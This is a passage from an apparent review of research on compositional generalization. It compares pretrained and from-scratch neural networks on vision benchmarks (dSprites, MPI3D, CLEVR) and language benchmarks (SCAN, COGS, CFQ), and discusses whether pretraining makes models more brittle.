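Another measurement suggests that the amount of training data is not the whole explanation. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained a simple classifier to tell from a network's activity whether two image patches belong to the same object. Always answering "no" would be right 72.6% of the time. The classifier reached 90.2% with a large DINOv2 network, 84.2% with one trained on ImageNet labels, 82.9% with CLIP and only 76.3% with MAE. CLIP scored slightly below the ImageNet network despite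 being trained on many more pictures.

Even networks that group patches into objects do so mainly over short distances. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that in both DINO and CLIP networks, the signal that two patches belong to the same object weakens as the patches get farther apart. The objects in the same-or-different tasks covered only four patches, so those tasks would not have exposed this weakness.

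Some pretraining can even make properties more entangled. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined how image networks encode the number of dots in pictures of black and white dots, and the proportion that are white. In all 12 architectures, pretraining on photographs made the two codes more separate than in networks with random weights. But pretraining one of the architectures on photographs with shuffled labels made the codes more entangled than they were with no training. Pretraining on structured artificial patterns instead of photographs separated them.

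Encoding the two properties more separately also seemed to help when they conflicted. Cho and colleagues tested pairs of pictures in which the one with the higher proportion of white dots had fewer white dots. A simple classifier using a pretrained network's activity identified the picture with the higher proportion 60.6% of the time, compared with 49.9% for an untrained network. As in the T5 study, the comparison was with untrained networks, not with networks trained from scratch on the task.

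### Newer models and another way to train

Newer models that combine vision and language have similar stages. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave models two pictures that shared a made-up name and a pattern, such as small, large, small. The models then had to give the name to one of two other pictures, either one with new objects in the same pattern or one with the original objects in a different pattern.

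In the larger models, early layers grouped the pictures by their objects and later layers grouped them by pattern. Switching off three attention heads in Google's Gemma-4-26B cut how often it chose the matching pattern from 100% to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When the model could reason step by step in words, it chose the matching pattern every time even with those heads switched off. It could therefore reach the answer in a second way. Ablation finds only the parts a model needs under the conditions of the test. Minegishi and colleagues did not train any of these models from scratch, so their results extend the two-stage finding but do not show what pretraining contributed.

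The main challenge to the idea that networks need pretraining for this task comes from Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*. They trained small image networks without pretraining on ten types of shape. With ordinary training, the networks mostly stayed at the level of guessing, even on the types they had trained on. The researchers then used the same pictures for meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that can adapt quickly to each type of shape:

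adapted weights = starting weights − step size × gradient of the error on a few examples.

Training adjusts the starting weights so that the adapted weights do well on further examples of the same type. A rule that works only for polygons helps little, because the next set of examples may contain arrows. With this method, a network with six convolutional layers was almost perfect on the types it had trained on. When the researchers left each type out of training in turn and tested the network on it, accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten types.

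One of the three exceptions was a set in which the "different" objects are mirror images. The meta-trained network did better than chance on it, while the CLIP transformer of Tartaglini and colleagues classified every pair as "same". The comparison is not quite even, because meta-learning lets a network adjust to a few labelled examples before each test, and the CLIP transformer had none. But the small networks had the same pictures under both methods, so neither their architecture nor a lack of data explains their failure under ordinary training. Meta-learning added the pressure they needed to learn a rule that works for every shape, without any general pretraining.

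## Recombining known visual attributes

In the same-or-different experiments, a ResNet-50 pretrained on photographs lost more accuracy than one trained from scratch when colour and texture were removed. In a much larger study, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 image networks and found that pretrained networks had a similar disadvantage on new combinations of attributes. Their results are the strongest benchmark evidence that pretraining can make a network more brittle.

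They used six collections of pictures:

- dSprites has white shapes on a black background.
- I-RAVEN has grey shapes from visual puzzles.
- Shapes3D has a solid object in a room with coloured walls.
- CLEVR has more detailed computer-generated solids.
- Cars3D has computer-generated cars seen from different angles.
- MPI3D has real photographs of objects held by a robot arm.

Each picture has labels for three to six attributes, such as shape, colour and position. The network's answer counts as correct only if it names every attribute correctly.

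### Which combinations to hold out

Suppose every picture shows an object with a shape, a colour and a size. The experimenters choose some values of each attribute, say star, yellow and large, and leave certain combinations of them out of training. A number c determines how unfamiliar the test pictures are. For each test picture, take the training picture that matches it on the most attributes. If there are I attributes in all, then

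c ≤ number of matching attributes ≤ I − 1.

The upper limit ensures that no test combination appeared in training. The lower limit is where experiments differ. To build a split, Camposampiero and colleagues go through every group of c + 1 attributes and remove the pictures in which all the attributes in the group have chosen values. With three attributes, c = 2 removes only the large yellow stars, while c = 1 removes every picture with two or more of the chosen values:

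| Picture | In training when c = 2? | In training when c = 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Large red circle | Yes | Yes |
| Large red star | Yes | No |
| Small yellow star | Yes | No |
| Large yellow circle | Yes | No |
| Large yellow star | No | No |

Only c = 1 will expose every fused pair of attributes. For example, a network might fuse shape and size, with one code for "large star" and another for "small star", but keep colour separate. It can still recognize a large yellow star when c = 2, because it has trained on large stars in other colours and on yellow objects. With c = 1, it has never trained on a large star of any colour, so it has no code for one.

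The choice of c can change accuracy greatly. On dSprites, a ResNet-101 trained from scratch got 21.3% of the new combinations right with c = 1 and 97.0% with c = 2. The amount of training data doesn't explain this difference, because every split keeps about 60% of the pictures for training. A higher c doesn't always make the task easier, since on MPI3D the same architecture scored 89.5% with c = 3 and 59.6% with c = 4.

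This makes older results hard to compare. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott and colleagues, 2021), an earlier large comparison of networks trained with labels, found that many design features meant to help networks generalize were not enough for new combinations. According to Camposampiero and colleagues, that study held out only one corner of the possible combinations, which corresponds to the highest c and could let fused attributes go unnoticed. The two studies got similar results on dSprites and Shapes3D, but the newer networks did much better on MPI3D. The reason is unclear, because the studies also differed in their image preparation, networks and tasks. For example, Schott and colleagues had networks estimate each attribute as a number instead of choosing a category.

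### The same architectures with and without pretraining

Camposampiero and colleagues tested three architectures both ways: DenseNet-121, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. The pretrained versions had learned to classify ImageNet photographs before fine-tuning. Across the six collections and all values of c from 1 upwards, this gives 57 comparisons. The pretrained version did worse on new combinations in all 57. These are the results for ResNet-152 with c = 1:

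| Collection | In distribution, from scratch | In distribution, pretrained | New combinations, from scratch | New combinations, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 100.0% | 99.9% | 28.4% | 9.4% |
| I-RAVEN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 40.1% | 5.4% |
| Shapes3D | 100.0% | 100.0% | 74.5% | 65.3% |
| CLEVR | 100.0% | 100.0% | 39.4% | 16.1% |
| MPI3D | 99.3% | 98.3% | 45.9% | 24.6% |
| Cars3D | 92.0% | 69.2% | 34.3% | 11.3% |

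On Cars3D the pretrained network was also much less accurate in distribution, so its low score on new combinations partly reflects a failure to learn the task. In all 36 of the 57 comparisons that come from the first four collections, both versions were at least 99.9% accurate in distribution. These comparisons meet the definition of brittleness much better than most of the evidence so far.

Some of the most striking gaps come from MPI3D with c = 3, and one of them is misleading:

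| Architecture | In distribution, from scratch | In distribution, pretrained | New combinations, from scratch | New combinations, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 96.9% | 73.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.5% | 99.2% | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 99.0% | 61.0% | 89.5% | 42.9% |

The pretrained ResNet-101 averaged only 61% in distribution, with a standard error so large that one of the three runs must have failed almost completely. If so, the other two averaged about 91% in distribution and 64% on new combinations. That 64% is still well below 89.5%, but the failed run accounts for part of the 47-point gap in the table.

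The scoring rule also makes gaps look large, because a mistake on any of MPI3D's six attributes makes the whole answer wrong. If mistakes on different attributes were independent, the DenseNet-121 scores of 96.9% and 73.1% would correspond to about 99.5% and 95% accuracy on each attribute. The pretrained network would still make about ten times as many mistakes, but it would usually recognize any given attribute.

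### What else could explain the gap

All three pretrained networks were convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns across the whole picture, and all were pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The study included no pretrained transformers and no networks pretrained on captions or unlabelled pictures, so its results can't show whether the problem is pretraining in general or only this kind of pretraining.

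ImageNet may be a particularly poor starting point for these tasks. A network that classifies photographs should give a dog the same label whatever its position or size, but several of these tasks ask for the position or size. The images are also very different from ImageNet's. Many are artificial, and Camposampiero and colleagues resized them to 64 by 64 pixels, or 128 by 128 for CLEVR, much smaller than ImageNet networks usually process. However, artificial images can't be the whole explanation, because pretrained networks also did worse on MPI3D, which consists of real photographs.

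The fine-tuning settings may matter too. Camposampiero and colleagues don't report the fine-tuning learning rate or whether they froze any layers. As the first section explained, such choices can determine how much a network relies on its pretrained features. They also ran a simpler test, in which a network had to name only two attributes and about 10% of their combinations were missing from training. The pretrained DenseNet-121 reached only 49% to 79% accuracy on its own training pictures in this test, depending on the collection, whereas it learned its training pictures almost perfectly in the main experiments with c of at least 1. This suggests that the settings didn't always suit the pretrained networks.

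In the simpler test, the disadvantage of pretraining was less consistent. On new combinations in Shapes3D, ResNet-152 scored 69.1% with pretraining and 69.0% without. On MPI3D, the pretrained version still did much worse, scoring 18.3% compared with 34.9%.

Unlike in the COGS experiments, longer training doesn't seem to help networks trained from scratch. Camposampiero and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 for up to 240 times as long on three of the collections. Its accuracy on new combinations did not improve, and in some cases its accuracy fell even in distribution. They did not try this with the pretrained networks.

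### A separate network for each attribute

The same study also tested whether building separate parts into the model helps. In its most modular design, each attribute has its own complete ResNet-18, so the network that predicts the colour shares no weights with the one that predicts the shape. This adds between 300% and 600% to the number of weights.

Attribute Invariant Networks are a smaller version, adding only 6.4% to 16% to the number of weights. Each attribute has its own first layer and its own output layer, with a single shared network between them that processes each attribute's signal separately. During training, a mistake about colour changes the colour layers and the shared network but not the first layer for shape. This builds in something like the routing that Csordás and colleagues think is hard for ordinary networks to learn.

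With c = 1, accuracy on new combinations in four of the collections was:

| Collection | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Separate first layers | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |

Across all the collections, separate first layers improved accuracy by an average of 23.4 points. Extra size is unlikely to be the reason, since the ordinary ResNet-152 is far larger than ResNet-18 and reached only 40.1% on I-RAVEN. The fully separate networks had one other advantage, an output layer designed to treat neighbouring values, such as two close sizes, as similar. This layer made little difference on most collections but helped considerably on dSprites.

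Models made of completely separate networks are modular but can still be brittle, and they got nearly half of the new combinations in CLEVR wrong. Each network still receives the whole picture. If yellow stars are missing from training, the shape network can learn to use yellow as evidence that an object isn't a star. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this kind of failure shortcut bias, and they show that it can happen even when a model's input represents the attributes separately.

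For the same reason, a low score with c = 1 doesn't prove that a network has fused its attributes. The pretrained networks may have had separate codes for shape and colour and still learned which values never go together. Camposampiero and colleagues didn't test this with masks, ablation or swaps, so their comparison supports the claim about brittleness but doesn't settle the claim about modularity.

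*Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (Mason, Sasaki and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar benefit from built-in parts when pictures were damaged in several ways at once. The researchers trained networks on clean pictures and on pictures with one kind of damage, such as blur, noise or rotation, and tested them on 160 combinations. A network with a separate module to undo each kind of damage consistently did better than networks without modules. But the researchers switched on the right modules for each test picture, which effectively gave the modular network information about the damage that the other networks lacked.

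### More pictures or more combinations

A second study, *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025), comes closer to testing why pretraining might help or hurt. The researchers separately varied the number of training pictures and the number of different combinations. They used two attributes with n values each, and every value appeared in k combinations during training. The grid of prices in the first section has n = 4 and k = 3.

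They first trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch with n = 3 and k = 2. In-distribution accuracy was close to 100%, but accuracy on new combinations often fell sharply. On coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at identifying the digit dropped by about 78%, to roughly 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing. This looks like shortcut bias. In training, each colour appeared with only two of the three digits, so a network could learn that a colour rules out the third digit, which is always the right answer on the held-out pictures.

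The drop on new combinations usually differed between the two attributes. In every collection, the networks handled at least one attribute fairly well, with a drop of between 3% and 17%.

With four times as many pictures of the same combinations, accuracy on new combinations was still 60 to 80 points lower than in distribution. But the main version of this experiment is unfair because each digit had only one colour (k = 1), so no network could tell the two properties apart. Better evidence comes from the version Uselis and colleagues ran on MPI3D with k = 2, where the training pictures do contain the necessary information. More pictures did not help there either.

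Training on more combinations did help. On the coloured digits, a network that saw each digit in 4 of 10 colours was 66.0% accurate on the missing combinations, while one that saw each digit in 8 of 10 colours was 95.1% accurate. Both trained on 60,000 pictures. Results also improved when each attribute had more possible values, even when k stayed the same.

Uselis and colleagues looked at which adjectives and nouns occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures, and found that most possible pairs never appear. "Tiny seat" and "melted apple", for example, are rare or absent. Pretraining on such general datasets therefore exposes a network to a huge number of pictures but only a small share of the possible combinations.

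### When the codes become factored

Uselis and colleagues also measured how far the codes inside the networks trained from scratch were factored. They split each code into a part for each attribute and a remainder, as Houghton and colleagues did with words and categories, and calculated

R² = 1 − (squared remainder ÷ squared variation around the average),

which comes to about 0.93 in the earlier example of "walk" and "run".

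The results depended on the share of possible attribute combinations included in training. Below about 10%, the networks' features often didn't identify the individual attributes well. At intermediate levels, a simple classifier trained on all the combinations could read both attributes accurately from the features, but the codes were only partly factored. Above about 75%, R² exceeded 0.8, and accuracy on new combinations was above 90% in most collections. Factored codes and good generalization appeared together, but the training data affected both, so this doesn't prove that one caused the other.

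There is a mathematical reason to expect a connection. If the codes are perfectly additive, a few known combinations determine the rest. In the grid of prices, a red circle costs 11, a blue circle 21 and a blue square 22, so a red square must cost 11 + 22 − 21 = 12. The same arithmetic applies to a network's codes, which are long lists of numbers. Uselis and colleagues prove that two combinations for each value are enough for a linear classifier to get every missing combination right, if the codes are perfectly additive and the parts for different values don't overlap too much.

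### Pretrained features left unchanged

They then examined four pretrained networks: a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, a ResNet-50 trained with DINO, and two larger transformers, one trained with CLIP and the other with DINOv2. CLIP and DINOv2 were the two kinds of pretraining that did best on the same-or-different tasks. They froze each network and trained only a small classifier on its features. On average across the collections, all four did better on new combinations than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, the opposite of what Camposampiero and colleagues found.

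The average is hard to interpret, because Uselis and colleagues first divided each network's scores by its own best score. A network whose accuracy rises from 50% to 60% starts at 0.83 on this scale, while one that rises from 60% to 95% starts at 0.63, although it is better throughout. The unadjusted results for FSprites, a collection of abstract shapes they made for the study, are easier to compare:

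| Pretrained network | Accuracy after training on 25% of combinations | On 50% | On 93% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 55% | 65% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 67% | 80% | 92% |
| Transformer, CLIP | 64% | 74% | 84% |
| Transformer, DINOv2 | 70% | 83% | 95% |

These figures are for classifiers with two hidden layers. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on 93% of the combinations scored 80.1%. Pretraining the network on ImageNet photographs with labels added about two points, while pretraining it with DINO on the same photographs without labels added twelve. If this holds more widely, the poor results in the larger study may have come from pretraining on labels, which was the only kind it included.

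The two studies also differ in whether they froze the pretrained features. Camposampiero and colleagues fine-tuned their networks, which could have changed the features to fit the combinations in the training set. When the features are frozen, only the small classifier on top can memorize those combinations. Fine-tuning may therefore have caused some of the brittleness, but neither study tested the same pretrained network both frozen and fine-tuned.

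The studies also scored their networks differently. Uselis and colleagues averaged the accuracy on two attributes instead of requiring a network to get every attribute right. They also used the test pictures to choose which saved copy of each network to report, so that every network, pretrained or not, had its best chance. Camposampiero and colleagues chose copies by in-distribution accuracy. In their simpler test, choosing by test accuracy would have added about 9 points on average. Choosing that way probably helps brittle networks most, so it could hide some of the difference between pretrained networks and those trained from scratch.

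Uselis and colleagues tested how factored the pretrained codes were by estimating a separate part for each attribute value from just two combinations, then using these parts to classify the missing combinations. Perfectly factored codes would have given perfect scores. On every collection, at least one network scored above 90% on some attribute, but none did on all attributes. CLIP was strongest on colour, and DINOv2 on shape and related attributes such as size and orientation. On MPI3D, all four networks were nearly perfect on colour and worse on shape.

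The pretrained networks therefore had partly factored codes, and the attributes they separated depended on the kind of pretraining. Uselis and colleagues reported R² only for the networks trained from scratch, because pretrained features also contain a lot of other information, which would distort the measure. Without a common measure, their results can't show whether pretraining or training from scratch produces the more factored code.

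## Parsing and transforming new sentences

The pretrained image networks in the previous section often did worse on new combinations than networks trained from scratch. In early tests with language, pretrained models did better. Later experiments suggested that part of their advantage came from words that had appeared in their pretraining data, and part from poor training of the models without pretraining.

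### Commands and logical forms

In SCAN, the benchmark from the mask experiments, a network translates simple commands into sequences of actions. For example, "turn left twice and jump" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP. The commands can be divided between training and testing in several ways. In one, "jump" appears in training only by itself, and the test uses it in combinations such as "jump twice". In another, the training commands take up to 22 actions and the test commands take more.

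In COGS, from the first section, the model writes a logical form for each English sentence. "Emma liked the hedgehog" becomes

hedgehog(x₃); like.agent(x₁, Emma) AND like.theme(x₁, x₃).

Here x₁ is the act of liking and x₃ is the hedgehog. Emma is the agent, the one who likes, and the hedgehog is the theme, the thing she likes.

The COGS benchmark has two kinds of test, word tests and structure tests. The word tests put a known word in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" appears in one training sentence, as the subject, and the test uses it as the object. The structure tests put known words in a new kind of sentence, such as one with more nested phrases than any in training ("the cup on the table in the room by the stairs"). *COGS* (2020), the paper that introduced the benchmark, reports poor results on deeper nesting. Results on the word tests improved significantly when the training set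 had 100 sentences for each such word instead of one.

### The first comparisons

Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, trained the small version of T5 with and without its pretrained weights on two benchmarks, SCAN and the harder CFQ. T5 is a language model pretrained to fill gaps in web text, most of it English. In CFQ, a model turns questions into database queries. The individual rules are about equally common in CFQ's training and test sets, but their combinations differ as much as possible.

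| Test | From scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" in new combinations | 1.4% | 84.1% |
| SCAN, "turn left" in new combinations | 45.7% | 73.0% |
| SCAN, "around right", a phrase missing from training | 5.3% | 31.8% |
| SCAN, longer action sequences | 19.4% | 10.9% |
| CFQ | 21.4% | 28.0% |

Pretraining helped most when the model had to substitute one word for another. Furrer and colleagues suggest that pretraining leads the model to represent similar words similarly, so that it can treat "jump" like "walk". Pretraining hurt performance on longer sequences, possibly because it interferes with building large structures from known parts, but they left that question open.

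They also tested CGPS, a network designed for SCAN. It represents words separately from how they fit together, so some modularity is built in. It scored 98.8% on the "jump" test, but this modularity did not make it robust on CFQ, where it scored only 7.1%, a third of what the small T5 scored without pretraining.

The size of the gap depends on the choice of non-pretrained network. Furrer and colleagues list another transformer without pretraining that scored 99.6% on the "turn left" test, well above the pretrained T5. They also chose how long to train on SCAN based on when accuracy on ordinary commands levelled off, which can stop training too early.

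Orhan avoided early stopping and trained every model until it had fully learned the training set. He also varied the pretraining data. These are his average scores on SCAN's seven tests and his scores on COGS:

| Model and pretraining data | SCAN, from scratch | SCAN, pretrained | COGS, from scratch | COGS, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, German to French | 59.4% | 70.6% | 62.7% | 83.4% |
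| T5-base, mostly English text | 43.3% | 65.2% | 32.3% | 83.3% |
| T5-base, mostly program code | 43.3% | 66.4% | 32.3% | 82.6% |
| T5-base, protein sequences | 43.3% | 32.5% | 32.3% | 16.1% |
| T5-3B, mostly English text | 3.3% | 76.3% | 15.5% | 84.1% |

Pretraining on German and French alone helped with two benchmarks written in English. So did pretraining mostly on code, although that data included some ordinary language. Orhan concludes that similar representations for similar English words can't be the main benefit. His separate SCAN scores are more mixed. On the "jump" test, T5-base scored 0% without pretraining, 5.2% after pretraining on code and 93.6% after pretraining on English, which fits Furrer and colleagues' explanation. But the translation model improved from 2.9% to 62.7% after pretraining without any English, which is hard to square with that explanation.

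Orhan did not find the same harm to longer sequences when pretraining on English. Pretraining raised T5-base's score on that test from 7.5% to 13.5%, and T5-3B's from 0.6% to 8.3%. But the translation model's score on "turn left" fell from 95.2% to 83.5%, so pretraining that helps on average can still make a network more brittle on a particular test.

### Why so many models score 83%

The successful pretrained models in Orhan's table all scored between 82% and 85% on COGS, despite large differences in size and data. Separate scores for the two kinds of test explain why. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, report these for T5:

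| Model | Word tests | Structure tests |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, from scratch | 51.1% | 0% |
| T5-base, pretrained | 96.3% | 5.3% |
| T5-XXL, pretrained | 97.4% | 0.6% |

The word tests make up about six sevenths of the benchmark, so a model that passes all of them and fails every structure test scores about 86%. Pretraining taught these models to use known words in new roles but gave them almost no ability to handle new structures. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites the same pattern in other models, with accuracy near 90% on word tests and near 0% on structure tests. A simpler format for the logical forms raised accuracy on structure tests only to 10%.

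These models are far smaller and older than the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are evidence about the effect of pretraining, not about what language models can do now. In the most recent work on COGS, Jabbar and colleagues (2025) still found one task that every then-current model failed.

### Hedgehogs the model had already met

The word tests have the same problem as in the first section, which is that the model may have already seen what it is being tested on in pretraining. T5's pretraining text almost certainly contained the word "hedgehog" many times, sometimes as a grammatical object. Kim and colleagues compare this to a famous test of whether children know how to form plurals. An experimenter shows a child a made-up creature called a "wug", then two of them, and waits for the child to say "wugs". If the test used a real word like "slug", the child could just remember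 having heard "slugs".

Kim and colleagues replaced the words in two ways. First, they used invented strings such as "bahufowu", after checking that none occurred in T5's pretraining text. T5 breaks such a string into familiar pieces. Second, they added 21 new symbols to T5's vocabulary, each with a new embedding, the list of numbers that represents a symbol at the network's input. They then fine-tuned T5 on COGS as before.

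T5-base's overall score fell from 83% to between 64% and 69% with the invented strings. With new embeddings, it fell to 32% when the embeddings started as random numbers, and to 6% with two other starting values.

A lower score could mean that the model struggles with new roles, or just with unfamiliar words. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues added a test that uses the replaced words in the role they had in training:

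| Model and replaced words | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, original words | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| T5-base, invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| T5-base, new embeddings, random start | 79.3% | 36.8% |
| T5-small, new embeddings, pretrained | 80.2% | 32.6% |
| T5-small, new embeddings, no pretraining | 90.2% | 87.4% |

T5-base did no worse when invented strings appeared in new roles than when they appeared in familiar ones. It had trouble with the strings, but whatever it learned about a string carried over to a new role, so it was not brittle here. The original score was too high, but these results don't show that the pretrained model had merely memorized which roles each word can play.

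Pretrained networks do much worse with the new embeddings. T5-small lost 48 percentage points of accuracy in new roles when pretrained and 3 when trained from scratch, though both versions had learned the training sentences perfectly. On the word tests, T5-base produced the new symbols when it should in about 97% of its answers, but it put them in the wrong formulas. These results are the clearest case in language of a pretrained network being more brittle than the same network trained from scratch.

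It is less certain how far this effect extends. Kim and colleagues pretrained other copies of T5-small on different amounts of text. Overall accuracy was 75% with no pretraining, 52% with 50 million tokens, 79% with 100 million, 72% with a billion, and 28% for the standard model, which had a trillion. The trend was weak (p = 0.07). The accuracy gap between familiar and new roles stayed below 9 points in every copy except the standard one, which had also trained on different text. Something about full pretraining caused the problem, but these experiments don't show whether it was the amount of text.

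Using new embeddings is also an unusual condition. People learning a new word hear sounds they already know, so their situation is closer to the test with invented strings. New embeddings matter when developers add symbols to a finished model, for example to stand for new products or people. Developers commonly start each new embedding at the average of the existing ones, so that it resembles what the network was trained on. In this experiment, that average was one of the two starting values that gave 6%.

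### Better training from scratch

The early comparisons also used a weak baseline. As the first section described, Csordás and colleagues, in *The Devil is in the Detail*, raised a transformer's COGS score from 35% to 81% without pretraining, close to the pretrained models' 83%. Both scores are below the 86% that a model can reach by passing only the word tests.

The original baseline was also unstable. Changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples, lowered its score to 2.5%. In the new setup, the score also depended on another apparently minor choice, the size of the numbers that represent a word relative to those that represent its position in the sentence. The same transformer scored 62% or 80% after the same number of training steps, depending on this scaling.

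Much of the difficulty with SCAN's longer sequences was knowing when to stop. A transformer that identifies words by their absolute position ("the 20th") tends to learn that answers end by a certain position. Csordás and colleagues used positions relative to other words instead. They also reused one set of weights in every layer, so that a rule learned in one layer would be available in the others. When training included sequences of up to 26 actions, the two changes together raised accuracy on longer sequences from 30% to 100%. With the usual limit of 22 actions, accuracy reached only 20%. At that limit, 80% of the test items also need combinations missing from training.

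Better settings did not help much on CFQ, where the best transformers without pretraining averaged 20% on the hard splits, about the same as before. In Furrer and colleagues' tests, pretrained T5 models scored between 28% and 41%, with larger models scoring higher. Poor tuning therefore explains much of the gap on COGS, but probably not the gap on CFQ.

Together, the two objections could even reverse the ranking on COGS. As the first section noted, replacing the words in *The Validity of Evaluation Results* drastically lowered accuracy only for pretrained models. If the well-tuned transformer also avoids that drop, its 81% would beat the 64–69% that T5-base scores with invented strings. But the two networks differ in size and design, so a proper comparison is still needed.

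### Word order or sentence structure

Changing a statement into a question tests knowledge of structure more directly. For example, "The dog has chased the cat that hasn't eaten" becomes "Has the dog chased the cat that hasn't eaten?" A word-order rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front gives this question, and so does a structural rule that moves the auxiliary of the main clause. The rules give different questions for "The dog that hasn't eaten has slept". The structural rule gives "Has the dog that hasn't eaten slept?" while the word-order rule gives "Hasn't the dog that eaten has slept?"

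Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, trained models only on questions that fit both rules, then tested them on sentences where the rules disagree. They did the same for turning active sentences into passive ones, where the word-order rule is to move the second noun to the front. To show the models every kind of sentence, half of the 100,000 training examples were sentences to copy unchanged. These are the results in English:

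| Model | Questions, familiar structure: whole sentence correct | Questions, new structure: right auxiliary | Passives, new structure: right noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, from scratch | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| T5 | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| mT5, a multilingual T5 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| BART | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| mBART, a multilingual BART | 100% | 59% | 80% |

The transformer trained from scratch had learned the task, so its collapse shows that it was brittle. Nearly all its wrong answers followed the word-order rule. At least in this comparison, pretraining led the model to learn the intended rule instead of this shortcut.

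However, the transformer had only one layer, while the pretrained models had 12. As a control, Mueller and colleagues gave the pretrained architectures random weights and trained them on the same examples. mT5 reached at most 50% accuracy on questions, about the same as picking one of the two auxiliaries at random, and 25% on passives. Depth alone was not enough, but a large network with random weights may need far more data to learn any stable rule, so this control doesn't show how a well-trained deep network would behave.

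Mueller and colleagues also considered whether the pretraining text had contained examples that revealed the correct rule. In about 118 million sentences from mT5's pretraining text, they found 13 statements with two auxiliaries that appeared next to the matching question. All 13 pairs were consistent with both rules. They estimate that mT5's entire pretraining included about two pairs that could have distinguished the rules. The text probably also contained many correct questions of the tested kind without the matching statement, and mT5 might have favored outputs that resembled them. Mueller and colleagues think this unlikely because the models often got the rest of the sentence wrong, for example by leaving a copy of the auxiliary in its old place.

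One of their experiments suggests how the pretrained model did it. They taught mT5 to form passives in English and tested it on German. It moved the correct noun to the front but otherwise followed the English steps, inserting "was" and "by" and leaving the German case endings unchanged. It seems to have learned a procedure that could find the object in either language. The network therefore appears to reuse one part for both languages, but they did not look inside it for that part.

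### Teaching structure without pretraining

*Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* shows that transformers can learn the structural rule from the task data alone. The researchers trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers for 300,000 steps on questions and on a verb-tense task. When in-distribution accuracy levelled off, average accuracy on the new question structures was still below 40%. With longer training, average accuracy reached about 80% on tasks where earlier studies had reported less than 20%, and several runs were nearly perfect. Networks of medium depth did best, which may be another reason why the earlier one-layer and 12-layer networks failed.

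The researchers also measured how closely each network's computation resembled a tree, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into sentences. The resemblance was strongest in networks of the depth that generalized best. But even the networks that failed had developed trees close to the correct grammar, so a roughly correct structure was not enough to produce the right answers.

Long training isn't the only difference from the earlier work. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, compared training objectives, again without pretraining. In each case the network lowers a sum of the form

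loss = −Σ log p(word i | the words before it).

If an example has 21 words and symbols, the last 10 of which form the question, language modelling trains the network to predict all 21. The method that Mueller and colleagues used trains it to predict only the question, not the original statement. Across five tasks, only language modelling consistently led networks to learn the structural rule.

Many language models pretrain with this same objective. Some of pretraining's advantage may therefore come from predicting whole sentences, which a network can also do with the task's own data. The kind of sentence also matters. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) finds that networks trained from scratch learn sentence structure when the data contain enough sentences with a clause in the middle, like "the dog that hasn't eaten has slept". To predict "has", a network has to use the word "dog" from before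 the clause.

Ahuja and colleagues also searched their trained networks for subnetworks by removing attention heads. They found one that followed the structural rule and another that followed word order. Both persisted throughout training, even when the full network clearly favoured one rule. Such a search can create subnetworks that the full network doesn't use, as Lepori and colleagues showed with random weights. But when Ahuja's team added training sentences that fitted only the structural rule, the word-order subnetwork disappeared, so it did depend on what the network had learned. The networks' modularity didn't guarantee robustness, because one of the separable parts followed the word-order shortcut.

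### When the training data permit a shortcut

A test item can look new without requiring anything new. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, study this with operations on strings of letters. One operation sorts the letters, another keeps only the vowels, and a third returns the most common letter. Applied to "banana", the three give "a" in any order, and the same happens with other strings whose most common letter is a vowel. A network that trained on one order can pass a test on another by giving the answer it already knows. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence, and measure it as

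shared equivalence = test sequences with an equivalent in training ÷ all test sequences.

They trained small transformers from scratch to output only the final result. As shared equivalence rose from 0 to 1, accuracy on new sequences rose from near zero to roughly 80%. In a version where each operation replaced letters according to its own random table, so that no two sequences were equivalent, accuracy was exactly zero. Networks that also trained on the intermediate results were almost perfectly accurate in that version, because they could learn each operation separately.

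Sequences that match on only some inputs can still make the results misleading. When the researchers counted two sequences as equivalent only if they agreed on at least 95% of inputs, accuracy on a split with no shared equivalence was still 84%. When they lowered the threshold to 1%, accuracy on such a split fell to 4%.

The other property they measure is module coverage: whether each operation appears in the same positions, and next to the same operations, in training as in testing. For a single position, the mismatch is

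shift = Σ p(test) × ln[p(test) ÷ p(training)],

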